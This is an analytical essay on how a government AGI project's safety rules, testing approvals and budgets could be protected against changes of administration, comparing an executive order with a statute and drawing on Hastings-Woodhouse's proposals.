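As in the Navy's reactor program, the technical standards can change as long as the authority behind them lasts. For an AGI project, that means the authority to demand tests, stop unsafe work and protect the models from theft.

Even a short gap in that authority could matter. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board vote at four points for each model: before the main training, after it, before the project's staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. If the project trained two models a year, the board would face at least eight votes:

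2 × 4 = 8

A board without a quorum for six months would miss about four approval decisions, and the project would have to stop or go ahead without approval. Britain was able to restore its Edinburgh supercomputer ten months after cancelling it, but no government could undo the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service.

A new government may also inherit a bad strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the Commission's recommendation for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A later government with better information might reasonably want to slow down. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had led them to accept too much risk.

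Rules can allow for changes of government by making it easier to stop training than to resume it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a junior technician or the president could halt training immediately, but resuming after a serious concern would need the board's approval. A new president could then make the project more cautious alone, but would need the board's agreement to make it less cautious. False alarms or sabotage could delay the project, which might itself be dangerous if a less careful rival were close behind. Still, the asymmetry makes sense as a starting point, since a mistaken pause usually delays a project by weeks or months, while the release of an unsafe system might be impossible to undo.

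### How new leaders treat what they inherit

A new government would probably keep the project. Most federal programs survive a change of president, and few presidents would want to abandon a lead over China. But a new president would want to shape such an important program, and changing its safety rules would be much easier than closing it. NASA's human spaceflight program and the AI Safety Institute both survived, but their missions changed.

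A safety strategy could also shift without an election, as the Trump administration's changes of course on model testing in 2026 showed. An AGI project would face new evidence and new rivals every few weeks, so its founders might abandon their strategy before any successor could.

Defense programs may be steadier, and an AGI project in the Pentagon could expect lasting budget support, as missile defense has had. But the changes in missile defense's goals and the dispute over Anthropic's limits suggest that the project's safety strategy would be less secure than its budget. The Navy's reactor program is a better precedent for safety, but Rickover had 34 years to build its habits, and an AGI project might have only two years before its first change of government.

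Military secrecy would also make changes harder to see. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise to audit the project, but that would help only while the inspector kept the job. In his first week back in office in 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

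Private developers also change course, and they can do so without a new law or an election. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was pulling ahead. OpenAI abandoned Superalignment, its research program on controlling AI that is smarter than people. A single state project would remove some of this competitive pressure, though foreign rivals would remain.

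State control would make each change to safety rules more important, though it would not necessarily make the rules less stable. When one of several companies weakens its rules, the others may keep theirs, and customers, staff and regulators can compare them. If a state project had absorbed all the leading companies, a single presidential decision could change the rules for all the strongest models in the country.

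### Why safety work is easier to cut

Capability work, which makes the models more powerful, produces results that a president can announce. Successful safety work mostly prevents problems, and cutting it may do no visible harm until after the president who cut it has left office. Capability work would also have stronger defenders in Congress, because data centers and power plants bring many more jobs to particular districts, especially in construction, than a testing team of a few hundred people does.

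Safety experiments and training would also compete for the same chips. A manager could move computing time from safety experiments to training without moving money between accounts, and Congress might never hear about it.

Long contracts add to the imbalance. Suppose a project has $100 billion a year, of which it has committed $80 billion to contracts for chips, buildings and electricity. Of the other $20 billion, half pays for safety and half for capability research. Congress then cuts the budget by 10 percent. If the project cannot reduce its contracts, and splits the $10 billion cut evenly between the two kinds of research, the results are very different:

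Safety: 5 ÷ 10 = 50 percent

Capability, including the contracts: 5 ÷ 90 ≈ 6 percent

Nobody in this example wanted to weaken safety. The cut fell there because salaries and experiments were easier to stop than construction.

Security and basic reliability would be better protected than other safety work because they would have strong supporters inside the project. Generals want to keep models away from foreign spies, and officials who use a model want it to follow instructions. Testing that could delay a release and research that may take years to produce results are most at risk. A separate appropriation account for safety would help, but Congress would also have to reserve computing time, because safety teams with funding might still lack chips.

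### A project begun in 2027

Suppose the government starts an AGI project in mid-2027. By January 2029 its staff use one model every day and have partly trained a stronger one. The safety director wants three more months of tests before training continues. The new president, who believes China is close behind, does not want to wait.

In one version, the previous president issued an executive order that created the project, the safety director's job and the testing rule. The project's money came from funds Congress had already appropriated. The president relied on the Defense Production Act to bring in the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the act could let the government compel them to accept contracts, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

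In the other version, Congress passed a statute that gives the safety director an eight-year term and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct. It also puts $10 billion for safety in a separate account, available until spent, and bans further training of large models without the director's written approval.

| When the new president could act | Under the executive order | Under the statute |
|---|---|---|
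| On the first day | Withdraw the testing rule, dismiss the director and resume training | Halt the project, or dismiss the director and name a temporary one |
| Within a year | Reassign safety staff and chips, and rewrite contracts | Do the same, slow safety spending, and install a permanent director who weakens the tests |
| Only with Congress | Get more money or move it between accounts | Repeal the approval rule, or cancel the safety account or spend it on training |

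Under the order, a new president could end the safety strategy on January 20, the day they take office. The tests would continue only if the president wanted them or if enough staff and contractors objected to stopping.

The statute is stronger, but the director's fixed term is its weakest part. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss a director with the power to block training, and a temporary replacement might approve the training the same day. Congress could guard against this by requiring approval from a Senate-confirmed director. Training would then wait for a confirmation vote, which often takes months, though a friendly Senate could move faster.

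Because the protected money would not expire, a pocket rescission could not cancel it, but a new Congress could take it back through reconciliation. The approval rule would probably be harder to repeal, because reconciliation covers only budget matters and opponents of repeal could usually insist on 60 votes in the Senate. If Congress could protect only one, the rule would be the better choice, as long as the project still had staff who could run the tests.

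A president might also ignore the rule. In a secret project few people would know, and fewer would have the right to sue. The courts would be slow even if someone did. Rebecca Slaughter's case took 15 months, from her dismissal to the Supreme Court's decision. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons would double about 4.2 times in that period:

2^4.2 ≈ 18

By the time a court ruled on whether the project could train a model, the project might have replaced that model several times. Penalties for individuals would work sooner. If the statute made officials and contractors personally liable for training a model without approval, the companies running the data centers would have a reason to refuse immediately.

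The statute would also restrain the outgoing president. The 2028 election is on November 7, 74 days before the handover. A president whose party had just lost might want to finish the stronger model before leaving, or deploy it so widely that a successor could not easily withdraw it. The order would not prevent this, because the president who signed it could change it at any time.
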